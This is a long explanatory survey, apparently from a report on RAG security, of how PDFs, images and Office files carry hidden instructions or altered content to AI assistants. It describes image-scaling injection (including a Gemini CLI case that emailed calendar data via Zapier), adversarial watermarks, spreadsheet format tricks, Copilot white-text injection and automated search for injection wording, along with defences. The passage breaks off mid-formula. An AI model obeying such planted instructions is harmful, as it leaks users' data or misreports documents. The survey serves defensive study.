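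The font-decoding rule flagged 0.24% of the web files and 6.81% of the papers. It flagged so many papers because most are written in LaTeX, a typesetting system whose tools often embed fonts without a ToUnicode map. The researchers inspected 30 randomly chosen flagged files and found nothing malicious. If a library received 10,000 harmless papers and 10 malicious ones, the rule would flag about 681 of the harmless papers at that rate. Even if it caught all 10 malicious ones, staff would have to open about 69 files for each real attack. Liu and Ming therefore recommend comparing the page and text more closely when a file triggers this warning, and advise against blocking such files outright.

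In 2017, Markwood and colleagues proposed detecting altered fonts by drawing each character that a document uses from each of its fonts once and using OCR to check whether the shape matches the character. This takes 100 to 2,000 checks per document, while OCR of the whole text has to recognise 50,000 to 75,000 characters. Look-alikes cause some false alarms; for example, OCR reads the Icelandic letter þ as a p. The method therefore needs a list of characters that resemble one another. It would not detect a hidden paragraph or a changed reading order if every character is correct.

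### Identifying the extractor from its mistakes

An outside sender normally doesn't know which extractor a company uses, but the extractor's mistakes can reveal which one it is. When a page in the font-decoding test displays ABC, the PDFMiner loader returns ABC, PyMuPDF returns CAB and OpenDataLoader returns nothing. Liu and Ming combined four such probes in a four-page document, and no two of the 16 stacks extracted the same text from it. Two probe documents were enough to distinguish seven PDF loaders in LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models.

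These were controlled tests with known software. In a live service, other steps may clean up or rearrange the text before anyone sees it, so a result points to a family of extractors but rarely to an exact version. In one case, Kimi's web chat showed a record of using PyPDF2 but gave an answer inconsistent with that library.

Operators can use such probes to learn how their own supplier processes a PDF. An attacker can use them too, if the system returns answers about uploaded files. Harrow Pumps would rarely see the accounts assistant's answers, but it may not need to. A false ToUnicode map would be a reasonable guess, since it worked on 13 of the 16 stacks.

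### How vendors have responded

Liu and Ming informed all seven vendors before they submitted the study, and described the coordination as ongoing. They caution against treating a vendor's reply as confirmation that the problem affects that vendor. The drop from 21 to 18 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may be a deliberate fix or a side effect of another change.

In an earlier case, involving a web page, the harmful text was instead the one that people saw. Paz's *Poisoned Typeface* describes how the security company LayerX used a custom font to show visitors instructions that would give an attacker control of their computer, while the page's underlying text was harmless fan fiction about a video game. In December 2025, eleven AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, told the user that the page was safe.

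According to LayerX, Microsoft accepted the report within a day and was the only vendor to fully address the problem. Google first gave it a high priority and later closed it. Most of the others called it out of scope, and Anthropic closed it the day it arrived, citing its exclusions for social engineering and for the content of model responses. LayerX sells security products, so it benefits if the finding is taken seriously. The social engineering objection has some force, because a visitor has to be persuaded to follow the instructions on the page. An employee who asks a RAG assistant for the total of an invoice, by contrast, is using the system as intended.

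A company that builds its own RAG system chooses the extractor itself, so it cannot leave the repair to a model vendor. Within LangChain, a developer can load the same invoice with PyPDF, which let through 20 of the 25 mechanisms, or with OpenDataLoader, which let through 11. The same language model may answer the question in both cases.

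## How can scans, screenshots and other images carry instructions?

Reading a page only from its pixels avoids a false text layer, but images can also carry instructions. An attacker can write instructions in a picture using letters that software reads and people overlook, or make a picture whose content changes when software shrinks it. Related attacks contain no instructions but alter pixels so that a document model misreads a page that people read correctly.

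### Text in the picture

Suppose Harrow Pumps sends its invoice as a scan and adds a line of pale grey text at the bottom that tells any AI assistant to report that the accounts department has approved the bill. A clerk may mistake the line for a smudge or miss it. The line's effect depends on how the page enters the index.

OCR turns the line into ordinary text without acting on its meaning. Many engines first convert the page to black and white, using a separate threshold for each area, so letters only slightly darker than the surrounding paper can come out solid black. The index then stores the instruction as text with the rest of the invoice, where a text filter can examine it.

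A VLM that describes pictures during ingestion may itself obey an instruction printed in a picture. If asked to describe the DISPUTED stamp, it could follow a sentence printed beside the stamp and write that the stamp says PAID. The index would then contain the false description but not the instruction, so a filter that checks the index for instructions would find none. The instruction doesn't have to meet the retrieval condition, because the VLM processes every picture on arrival, but the false description does.

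With page-image retrieval, an instruction written on a page stays in the image until the system retrieves that page for a question. The vision-language model (VLM) then reads the instruction together with the question. Greshake and colleagues misled LLaVA with an instruction in an image, but they gave it the image directly rather than through retrieval.

This method requires little of the ingestion software. The attacker only needs a shade of lettering that the clerk won't notice but that stays legible after scanning, compression and resizing.

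In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies of instructions in images test each image at a single size. In practice, the model often receives a smaller version of the image than a person sees, and the two versions can differ in more than sharpness.

### How shrinking changes a picture

Software that shrinks an image has to turn many pixels into one. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the others. Take a square of 16 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

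| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 3 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 4 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Suppose the software reduces this to two pixels by two and keeps A1, C1, A3 and C3. A person looking at the original sees a white square with two black specks. The shrunken version is half black:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 250 |
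| Bottom | 250 | 0 |

If the software had averaged each block of four pixels instead, the two dark corners would have come out at about 188, a light grey.

The effect grows with the amount of shrinking. When an image goes from 3,000 pixels a side to 300, each new pixel replaces 100 old ones. Nearest-neighbour scaling uses only one of those 100. Bilinear and bicubic scaling, which are smoother and very common, use 4 and 16, unless the software applies antialiasing, which spreads the calculation over a wider area. Bicubic scaling gives some of its 16 pixels much more weight than others. An attacker can therefore control the small image by changing only the pixels that most affect it, leaving most of the large image unchanged.

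Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, write this as an optimisation problem. S is the harmless picture, T is the small picture that the attacker wants the model to receive, and Δ is the change to S:

minimise ‖Δ‖², subject to scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

The result, S + Δ, looks like S at full size and like T after shrinking. The formula depends on the scaling method and the target size but not on the model, so the same file works against any model that receives images through the same scaling step. An attacker who doesn't know the method or the size can work them out by sending test images to the system.

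### From hidden wolves to hidden instructions

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) first described the attack in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. They made pictures of sheep measuring 224 by 672 pixels and gave them to an image classifier that accepts only 224 by 224. After the program shrank the pictures, the classifier labelled them as a white wolf and a lynx. The default scaling functions of three popular machine-learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, were vulnerable.

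In tests reported in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020), a hidden picture appeared clearly only when the model shrank the image to the size the attacker had chosen. Lohn hid 1,000 pictures of 299 by 299 pixels in other pictures of 2,000 by 2,000 by changing about 9% of the pixels. Inception v3, a classifier that shrinks its input to 299 by 299, identified the hidden picture 86.6% of the time, almost the same as its 86.9% on ordinary pictures. VGG16, a classifier that shrinks its input to 224 by 224, identified the hidden pictures no more often than chance, though the altered pixels cut its accuracy on the visible ones from 71.3% to 34.3%.

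These early attacks changed how a classifier labeled an image. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used the same weakness to deliver instructions to commercial products. In its main demonstration, a user uploads a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When the software shrinks the picture, its large dark areas turn red, revealing black letters. The model reads the letters and uses Zapier, a service that links applications, to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker.

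Gemini CLI showed no preview of the shrunken picture, and it did not ask before emailing the data, because the default configuration for the Zapier connection approved every action automatically. Trail of Bits also succeeded against Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI agent product. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture instead of the version the model received, which made the attack harder to notice. In these demonstrations the image came from a user, not from an index. Trail of Bits reported no success rates, image sizes or model versions, so its account shows that the attack works on real products but not how often.

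In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to automate the attack. Their program sends an altered image to the model, scores the response and alters the image again, for up to 50 rounds. They tested it on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 images sent directly through Google's API. They give 4,368 by 4,368 pixels as an example image size.

The paper's abstract claims success in 84.5% of attempts, compared with 32.1% for non-adaptive attacks, but neither figure appears in the results section. That section reports 87% and 91% for two search methods, with 100 trials each, and no test of a non-adaptive attack. The program is also supposed to query the model in every round, yet the faster method needed 23 rounds on average and only 12 queries. Zeeshan and Satti count an attack as successful if it reaches any "adversarial goal", such as a changed classification, so it is unclear how often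 Gemini followed a hidden instruction. The paper therefore shows no support for the claimed advantage over non-adaptive attacks, and its success rate is weak evidence.

### Instructions that appear only in a thumbnail

Zhao and colleagues tested a different kind of picture more carefully. They used an image generator to draw scenes with busy textures, such as foliage or woven fabric, in which broad areas of light and dark form the letters of an instruction. At full size the texture dominates. Shrinking averages the texture away and leaves the letters. (People can get a similar effect by looking at such pictures from across a room.)

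The researchers made 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels and shrank them to 64 by 64 themselves before giving them to the models. An attack succeeded if the model reported the hidden text in the small version but not at full size. The average success rate across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash was 58.75%. Images from an existing generator that blends text-like patterns into scenes reached 41.08%.

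The effect weakens at larger sizes, with average success falling to 17.68% at 128 by 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 by 224 and 5.60% at 336 by 336. This limits its use against documents. A page shrunk to 64 pixels high has little more than one pixel per line of print, so a system that shrank pages that far could not read them. Icons and thumbnails are more plausible carriers.

These figures also measure whether the models read the text in the images rather than whether they obeyed it, since the prompt asked them to describe the image and any text in it. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages that an AI agent was using. The agent based on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 68% of cases, against 37% for the comparison images. It took a related harmful action in only 4% of cases, against 2.3% for the comparison images, a difference of about five cases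 in 300. For the GPT-4o agent, harmful actions rose from 1.7% to 3.7%.

### What resizing attacks would need in a knowledge base

Trail of Bits and Lohn altered individual pixels. Such an attack works only if ingestion leaves those pixels intact until the final resizing, and if that resizing uses the method and size the attacker prepared for. A screenshot stored as a PNG and later passed on unchanged could meet both conditions. A picture inside a PDF is a poor candidate because the renderer redraws the whole page at its own resolution, which blends neighbouring pixels. Saving the page as a JPEG changes the pixels again.

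Zhao's pictures should tolerate such changes better because their letters are made of broad areas rather than single pixels. But the letters would still have to become readable at the size the model receives, and the results at 224 and 336 pixels suggest they rarely would.

In page-image retrieval, the encoder that builds the index and the VLM that answers the question may shrink the same file to different sizes. Lohn hid two pictures in one photograph of a sloth: a shark that appears when the photo is shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and a boat that appears at 224 by 224. In principle, an attacker could use this trick so that the encoder receives a page that ranks well and the VLM receives an instruction. Neither Lohn nor the later studies tried this against a retrieval system.

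### Defences against resizing attacks

The most direct protection is a scaling method that uses every pixel. When Lohn turned on antialiasing, Inception identified the hidden pictures in 0.3% of cases, which is chance level, and the visible ones in 82.1%. Antialiasing also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about two percentage points, and it can make scaling large pictures orders of magnitude slower. Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling, which gives all pixels equal weight, or a filter that repairs the vulnerable pixels from their neighbours before scaling.

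Xiao and colleagues thought in 2017 that bicubic scaling was less vulnerable. Trail of Bits later built an attack on it, and now advises against searching for the least vulnerable method. It recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images, or else showing the user the exact picture the model will receive.

A preview helps a person who has just uploaded a picture, but it helps much less in a RAG system, where the person asking the question usually hasn't uploaded the file and may never see it. An operator can shrink every picture safely during ingestion, but if a hosted model shrinks it again, the operator can't see or choose the method. Reducing the picture to a size the model accepts unchanged is therefore safer.

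Detectors look for traces of the attack in the original file. The altered pixels lie on a regular grid, which produces peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum (a description of the image as a sum of waves). Quiring and colleagues used these peaks to tell attacks from ordinary photographs with at least 99.9% accuracy when the hidden picture filled the whole image. The better of their two spectrum methods reached 90% when the attack changed only a small patch, which is more like a short instruction in the corner of a page.

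An attacker who knows about this check can add misleading peaks. In the whole-image test, these peaks reduced the accuracy of the other spectrum method from 100% to 62%, while 99% of the attacks still misled the classifier.

A second approach shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. This is harder to evade because any content that appears in the small version remains after enlargement. It detected whole-image attacks with 98.5% accuracy but did no better than chance on small patches. A filter from *Decamouflage* (2020) replaces each block of pixels with its darkest value to bring out the hidden picture. In Quiring's tests, it was 85% accurate on whole images but also failed on patches.

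All of these tests used photographs. Documents could set off false alarms more often because they contain many regular patterns, such as lines of print and table grids. Quiring and colleagues note that an older spectrum method would flag an ordinary photograph of a radiator grille.

Averaging does not stop the pictures that Zhao and colleagues made, because it brings out the letters. In their defence test, area scaling left the success rate at 67%, compared with 68% without a defence. JPEG compression, blurring and random masking did no better. Zhao and colleagues therefore built ScaleGuard, which has a model read the full-size image and nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if text that was absent at full size keeps appearing in the smaller ones. This rule suits documents because ordinary print disappears when it shrinks.

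ScaleGuard reduced the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attack images. After the attacker adapted once, it reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 images. It rejected none of 70 harmless pictures, though its true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. A collection of 10,000 images would need 100,000 readings, but only once, during ingestion.

### Forged answers

Document models can also be made to misread a page at its normal size. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which small changes in pixel brightness will move the output towards a chosen result. These changes needn't form letters or any other recognisable shape.

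Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, applied this method to invoices. Their targets, Pix2Struct and Donut, answer questions about a page image without a separate OCR step. The attacker looks for a change δ to the page x that solves

minimise L(φ(x + δ), q, y\*), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel

Here q is the question, y\* is the answer the attacker wants, φ is the model's own image preparation, and L is a loss that falls as the model moves closer to giving that answer. The limit ε, which keeps the change small, was 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale for Pix2Struct and 32 for Donut.

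The test set contained 1,000 invoices with five questions each. When the attack could alter the whole page to change one answer, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut. The other answers on the page mostly stayed the same. Another version of the attack could alter only a square in the bottom right corner, where an invoice might carry a stamp or logo, but could make stronger changes there. It still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut. When the attacker tried to control two answers on one page, success on Donut fell almost to zero.

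In the single-question test, the attack always aimed to produce "No Answer". Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work for any text, including false amounts, but these success rates do not show how easily it would change 1,500.00 to 4,500.00.

The paper also tests attacks that only had to make the answer wrong. These results are harder to interpret because the models did poorly on unaltered invoices. Pix2Struct scored 51% and Donut 41%, where 100% means that every answer matches. The paper counts any answer that differs from the correct one as a success, so about half of Pix2Struct's answers would count without an attack. The targeted test largely avoids this problem.

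The researchers saved each altered page as a file, loaded it again and gave it to an unmodified copy of the model, with no retrieval step. In a RAG system, the fine pixel changes would have to survive rendering and compression, and the attacker would need to know the model and the question in advance. Changes made for one set of questions did not work for others. The attack therefore suits an automated process that asks for the total on every invoice better than an assistant that answers whatever employees type. Both models, Pix2Struct (282 million parameters) and Donut (176 million), are also small by current standards.

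### Adversarial watermarks

An attack on a knowledge base is more useful if it works for any question. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, created one by altering a watermark, which many business documents already carry. They printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across each page in pale diagonal letters, covering about 8% of the page, and then changed only the pixels inside those letters. The changes pushed the model's internal representation of the page as far as possible from that of the clean page. The attack required access to the model's visual component but no knowledge of the questions.

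The researchers compared the altered watermark with a clean page and an ordinary watermark. For question answering, they also tested an ordinary watermark whose letters contained random noise of similar strength.

| Test | Clean page | Ordinary watermark | Random noise | Adversarial watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL: similarity to the correct answer (1 is best) | 0.931 | 0.910 | 0.903 | 0.035 |
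| InternVL2.5: similarity to the correct answer (1 is best) | 0.917 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.308 |
| MinerU2.5: errors in extracted text (0 is best) | 0.055 | 0.064 | not tested | 0.839 |
| MinerU2.5: similarity to the correct table (1 is best) | 0.846 | 0.810 | not tested | 0.167 |

The first two rows cover 5,349 questions about 1,285 document pages. The adversarial watermark made Qwen2.5-VL fail on 96.8% of the questions it had answered correctly on the clean page, and InternVL2.5 on 71.9%. The ordinary watermark made them fail on 4.0% and 8.9%, respectively. Fifteen volunteers judged the whole text readable in about 98% of ratings with either watermark.

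The watermark's letters don't need to cover the text. When Han and colleagues placed them mostly in blank parts of the page, the attack still succeeded on 99% of questions with Qwen2.5-VL, but only 22% with InternVL2.5.

MinerU2.5 matters most for RAG because it is a parser, which converts pages to text and tables during ingestion. Like the OCR route, it marks out the regions of a page before reading them. For 200 pages, Han and colleagues combined the layout from one version of the page with the pixels from another to find out which step failed.

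| Layout taken from | Pixels taken from | Errors in extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked page | Attacked page | 0.847 |
| Clean page | Attacked page | 0.072 |
| Attacked page | Clean page | 0.843 |

The watermark caused MinerU2.5 to read the wrong areas of the page or skip parts of it. The parser read watermarked pages almost normally when given the correct layout, but failed even on unwatermarked pages when given the wrong one. On 37 of the 200 pages it found no regions, and the average share of a page's content that fell within a region dropped from 90% to 41%.

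Han and colleagues gave the pages to MinerU2.5 directly, but a RAG system that uses this parser would do the same with every new file, so the attack would take effect before retrieval. It only requires that the pixels reach the parser roughly as the attacker made them. Resizing, which triggers the attacks with hidden pictures, tends to weaken this one. When the researchers limited the longest side of the page to 1,280 pixels, success in the question-answering test fell from 98% to 17% for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 72% to 49% for InternVL2.5. A version of the attack designed for several sizes held up better, succeeding 33% and 64% of the time, respectively.

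The attack's success also depends on which model the watermark was made for. A watermark made for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 caused the 2-billion-parameter version to fail on 50% of questions, compared with 12% for an ordinary watermark. Watermarks transferred poorly between Qwen and InternVL, causing failures on 11% to 12% of questions, compared with 5% to 9% for ordinary watermarks.

The watermark disrupts the extracted text, but the attacker cannot control what replaces it, so it is better suited to removing information than to planting a false price. If Harrow Pumps had agreed to a price cap, it could send the signed agreement with such a watermark. Employees could read the cap on the page, but the assistant might have no record of it.

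## How can a table or spreadsheet change meaning on the way?

A spreadsheet can show a person one figure and give a model a false one, even without a false text layer or altered pixels. The file stores each value separately from the rules for displaying it, and many extractors copy the value but ignore the rules. An attacker can also plant instructions in a table's cells. Even when every value is extracted correctly, a model may misread a table whose rows and columns have become a line of text.

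### What a workbook stores

Word, Excel and PowerPoint have used Office Open XML (OOXML) as their default format since 2007. An OOXML file is a ZIP archive of smaller files called parts. In an Excel workbook, one part holds the cells of a sheet and another holds the formats that control their appearance. A cell contains a value and a reference to a format. If the cell has a formula, the file normally stores both the formula and its last result, and an extractor may return either.

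According to Microsoft's *Number format codes in Excel for Mac*, a number format changes how a number looks but not the value that Excel uses in calculations. Most formats only add a currency sign or round to two decimal places. Others show the number in thousands, add words to it or make the cell look blank. A user who selects the cell can still see the stored value in the formula bar.

Rows, columns and whole sheets can be hidden too, and a "very hidden" sheet doesn't appear in the menu of hidden sheets. Comments and defined names (labels that formulas use instead of cell addresses) also hold text outside the grid. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, treats hidden sheets, white text on a white background and formats that make a filled cell look empty as dangers. It accepts a hidden sheet only if the author discloses and justifies it.

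### A total that grows a thousandfold

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget whose total is stored as 1,000,000. A comma at the end of the cell's number format makes Excel show the value divided by a thousand, so a manager who opens the workbook sees $1,000 and may approve the budget. Markitdown, Microsoft's open-source converter, ignores the format and outputs 1,000,000, so an assistant that works from its output will report a million-dollar budget.

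Li tested such a cell in seven spreadsheet extractors. Markitdown, openpyxl, pandas, unstructured, calamine and Docling returned the stored value, and only Apache Tika/POI returned $1,000.

This format can cause errors even in a workbook that nobody has tampered with. Companies use it to show large amounts in thousands, usually under a heading such as "$ thousands". A cell that stores 1,000,000 then displays 1,000, which a person correctly reads as a million. But the extractor places the stored 1,000,000 under the same heading, and a model that applies the heading will report a billion.

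### What ten extractors read and leave out

Li tested ten open-source extractors across the three Office formats and compared their output with what each Office program shows by default. He calls any place in a file that can hold text a channel. He first analysed the code of three extraction libraries to find the channels they could read, then put a unique marker string in each channel and checked which markers appeared in the output. An ordinary search of the code found only 2 of the XML elements that python-pptx, a PowerPoint library, can reach, whereas Li's analysis found 179.

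At least one extractor's output differed from what a person would see in the default view on 31 channels. Extractors exposed hidden content on 19 of these and dropped visible content on the other 12.

| Format | Unseen channels exposed | Visible channels dropped | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | 5 | 3 | Exposes hidden sheets, hidden rows and defined names; drops chart text |
| Word | 4 | 8 | Exposes hidden text; drops headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes |
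| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 | Exposes speaker notes, hidden slides and text beyond the slide's edge |

Every extractor had some mismatches, and switching extractors may only replace one kind of mismatch with another. Tika/POI applied the number format and dropped none of the visible Excel channels, but it exposed four unseen ones, and no other extractor exposed more. Docling exposed only one unseen channel, but it returned the stored million without applying the number format.

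Attack files are hard to pick out because ordinary files have the same features. In a sample of 2,229 files from a research corpus and national open-data portals, 7% of spreadsheets had a format that materially changed a value, 6% had a hidden sheet and 5% had a hidden row. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of presentations and footers in 56% of Word documents. A filter that rejected every file with any of these features would reject much of a normal collection.

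### Hidden words and reordered slides

Word lets users hide any stretch of text, even part of a word, and 7% of the sampled Word documents contained hidden text. All six Word extractors join neighbouring fragments without a space, so any that read hidden text will turn a hidden "un" followed by a visible "authorized" into "unauthorized". The result is an ordinary dictionary word, so a filter has nothing unusual to detect.

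Slides can produce reading-order mismatches like those in PDFs because OOXML doesn't define a reading order for text boxes. Li made a slide with four boxes in two rows, and four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned them in the wrong order. Two used the order in which the file lists the boxes. The other two sorted the boxes strictly by vertical position, so a shift of less than a pixel was enough to change the order. Li exploited both weaknesses with a slide that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client". The extracted text read "Client indemnifies Contractor", which shifts the cost to the other party.

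### Five attacks on eight systems

Li built five attacks from these mismatches. None of the files contained an instruction to the model.

- **Hidden claim:** a compliance report with an invisible statement that the company holds a security certificate.
- **Dropped limit:** a manual that gives the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, only in its footer.
- **Number format:** a workbook that displays $1,000 and stores 1,000,000.
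- **Slide order:** the reversed indemnity clause.
- **Split word:** an audit finding in which "authorized" becomes "unauthorized".

In October 2026, he tried them on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which are programs that write and run their own code to inspect a file. An attack succeeded if the response adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

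| Attack | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | Microsoft 365 Copilot | GitHub Copilot CLI | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden claim | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Dropped limit | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Number format | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Slide order | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Split word | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
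| All five | 100% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 86% | 82% | 24% | 22% |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials. The number format was the most effective, succeeding at least nine times on seven of the eight systems.

The attacks' success rates differed widely between products from the same vendor. They misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials but Claude Code in 24%. For Google, the rates were 100% for Gemini and 22% for Antigravity. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the file and inspected its parts, and Antigravity sometimes reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. Copilot CLI and Codex relied on the text that standard extraction returned.

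These percentages are less precise than they look, because Li used very few documents for each attack and repeated the trials on them. Li also asked the chat assistants only to "Summarize this file", while the coding agents got requests suited to each document, such as a question about the total due. A short summary might leave out a pressure limit simply to save space, so the dropped-limit results for chat assistants are the hardest to interpret.

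To isolate the effect of extraction, Li ran a separate experiment in which he gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 a neutral question and the text that markitdown had extracted from the attack files. He left out the slide attack because its result depends on the extractor. All three models gave the false answer in all ten trials of each remaining attack, and the right answer every time when the text came from a clean version of the document. Opus 5.5 compared the inflated total with the line items, but these had also lost their formats, so the sum agreed. Harrow Pumps could send an invoice whose stored amounts are all a thousand times too large, and the arithmetic would still be correct.

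Li also imported the files into Notion, a workplace document application, and asked four models about them there. All five attacks succeeded every time with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which answered from the extracted text alone. GLM-5.3-max resisted only the dropped-limit attack. Grok-4.6-xhigh resisted all five because it also had a vision-language model read the rendered document.

Operators of commercial products often can't tell which of these routes their files take. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026), which describes one such product's method, notes that vendors usually don't document how they pass spreadsheets to a model.

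### Prism: rebuilding what a person sees

Li's defence, Prism, applies the display rules that extractors skip. The OOXML standard fixes most of these rules, so a program can work out what Excel or Word would show without drawing the page. Li writes the calculation for a file f as

C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

Starting from the innermost step, the program does the following:

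1. *Atoms* collects every piece of content, such as cells, stretches of text and positioned objects.
2. *Visible* removes what the default view hides. This includes hidden rows and hidden text, as well as white text if the page behind it is white. It keeps a footer only if the document refers to it.
3. *Display* applies the number formats, so the stored 1,000,000 becomes 1,000.
4. *Order* puts the pieces in the sequence that the standard defines, and uses a rule of thumb to place Word's text boxes.
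5. *Serialize* joins them into text for the model.

The standard doesn't settle every case. Suppose a Word document contains the sentence "the contract is valid" and a floating text box with the word "not". Whether a person reads "the contract is not valid" depends on where the software draws the box. Prism sends such cases to a second component, which renders the file in both LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look and has a VLM read the two pictures. If the readings agree, Prism passes on the text in the order the VLM read it, but if they differ, it marks the passage as ambiguous.

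Prism restored the correct reading in all five attacks. Li then generated 28 more attack files with different values, wording and hiding places. The three models gave false answers all 84 times when they read markitdown's text, and never when they read Prism's. The new files used only mechanisms that Prism was built to handle, so the test shows that Prism doesn't depend on particular wording but gives little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar tricks. On 26 slide layouts, the rendering component recovered the right order in all 14 that had a single clear order, and it flagged one layout where the two programs disagreed.

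The calculation from the file takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document on average, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown. Rendering takes about 12 seconds per document. About 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and nearly all presentations contain text boxes or drawings that may need rendering. If a single machine handled the files one at a time, rendering those that may need it would take about seven hours for a set of 10,000 Word documents and about 33 hours for 10,000 presentations.

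Prism can replace an extractor or just check its output. As a checker, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), some of which did contain real mismatches, such as text outside the visible slide. To avoid more false alarms, the checker ignores changes in the order of whole lines, so it can miss a reversed clause if each text box forms its own line.

The fast component doesn't yet cover chart text or print headers in Excel, or hidden content in PowerPoint, the format with the most unseen channels. It also let through text half a point high. The rendering component might catch such text because it works from the rendered image, but Li has not tested this. Visible text written to influence the VLM's reading order is another open risk.

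Even if Prism works perfectly, displayed values aren't always the best input. A cell may show 12% but store 0.1174, and an analyst needs the stored figure for calculations.

### Instructions in cells

A planted instruction can work even when there is no mismatch between what a person sees and what the system reads, but hiding the text makes a person less likely to notice it. In October 2025, Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the researcher Adam Logue wrote instructions in white text across several sheets of an Excel workbook. When a user asked for a summary, Copilot followed the instructions instead, and the attack could expose the user's recent emails.

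*StruPhantom* (Feng and Pan, 2025) automates the search for attack wording that works against tabular agents, which answer questions about CSV, Excel, XML and JSON files. In its scenario, the attacker uploads a dataset to a public website, and somebody downloads it and gives it to an agent. The attacker has no access to the agent's internal workings but can query the same language model through its API.

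The search begins with eight handwritten instructions. Each new version of this set becomes a branch of a tree, and a score decides which branch the program develops next:

score = rewards / visits + √(2 · log(parent visits / visits))

The first term favours sets that have often succeeded. The second favours sets the program has rarely tried, so that it doesn't settle too early on one kind of wording.

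One language model rewrites an instruction by rephrasing it, changing its length, combining it with others or writing a fresh version, but must keep the essential part, such as a web link, unchanged. Another model rejects rewrites that no longer serve the attacker's goal. The program then tests the new instruction on a stand-in agent that writes out its reasoning. If the instruction fails too often, another model uses this reasoning to revise the wording. The improved version replaces the weakest instruction in the set, and the cycle repeats. For one goal, the success rate reached nearly 90% by the twentieth round.

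Feng and Pan placed the instructions in random cells of a public table of Titanic passengers with 891 rows and 12 columns. Their three goals were to make the agent recommend a link to a nonexistent website, output a set sentence and run unrelated code. The agents used Qwen-turbo, GLM-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all since replaced.

Each of the four models was used in two agents. One loads the file as a data table and uses commands to select rows and columns. The other retrieves entries from a vector database by their embeddings, as a RAG system does. The table gives success rates averaged across the four models, calculated from the individual results.

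| Goal | Data-table agents | Vector-database agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a link | 44% | 75% |
| Output a sentence | 58% | 84% |
| Run code | 31% | 55% |

The agents that used an index were easier to attack on average. The difference was largest for GPT-3.5-turbo, where success with the link rose from 12.5% to 93.75%. One likely reason is that a data-table agent can count or filter rows without putting every cell's text in the model's input, whereas a vector-database agent retrieves entries to put them there. Feng and Pan don't report how often the database retrieved the planted entries, so we can't separate the retrieval condition from the generation condition.

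The search improved on the handwritten instructions, raising average success with the link from 37.5% to 60% across all eight agents. Success was highest on Qwen-turbo, which the stand-in agent also used, and much lower on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 25% and 44% for the two agents. Many of the rates are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests small tests.

The results also varied by file format, and the search beat the handwritten versions in every case.

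| Goal | Excel | XML | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a link | 70% | 60% | 63% |
| Output a sentence | 97.5% | 32.5% | 92.5% |
| Run code | 43.75% | 40.25% | 12.5% |

In the paper's introduction, the researchers claim 92.0% success on "two real-world tabular agents". This equals the average for the two Qwen-turbo agents they built themselves. They also show screenshots of successful attacks on agents they set up on the commercial platforms Coze and Doubao, but give no success rates for these.

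### The same facts in a different order

Reordering a table's rows or columns normally doesn't change its meaning, as long as the headings stay with their values. The price table on the Harrow invoice has three rows below the headings and five columns, which allows 720 arrangements (3! × 5!). A language model processes each arrangement as a different sequence of text.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, looked for the arrangements that cause the most errors. They kept the headings in the first row and removed questions that depended on position, such as those about the last row. For a table T, a question q and its correct answer a, the attack looks for

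maximise L(P_r T P_c, q, a)

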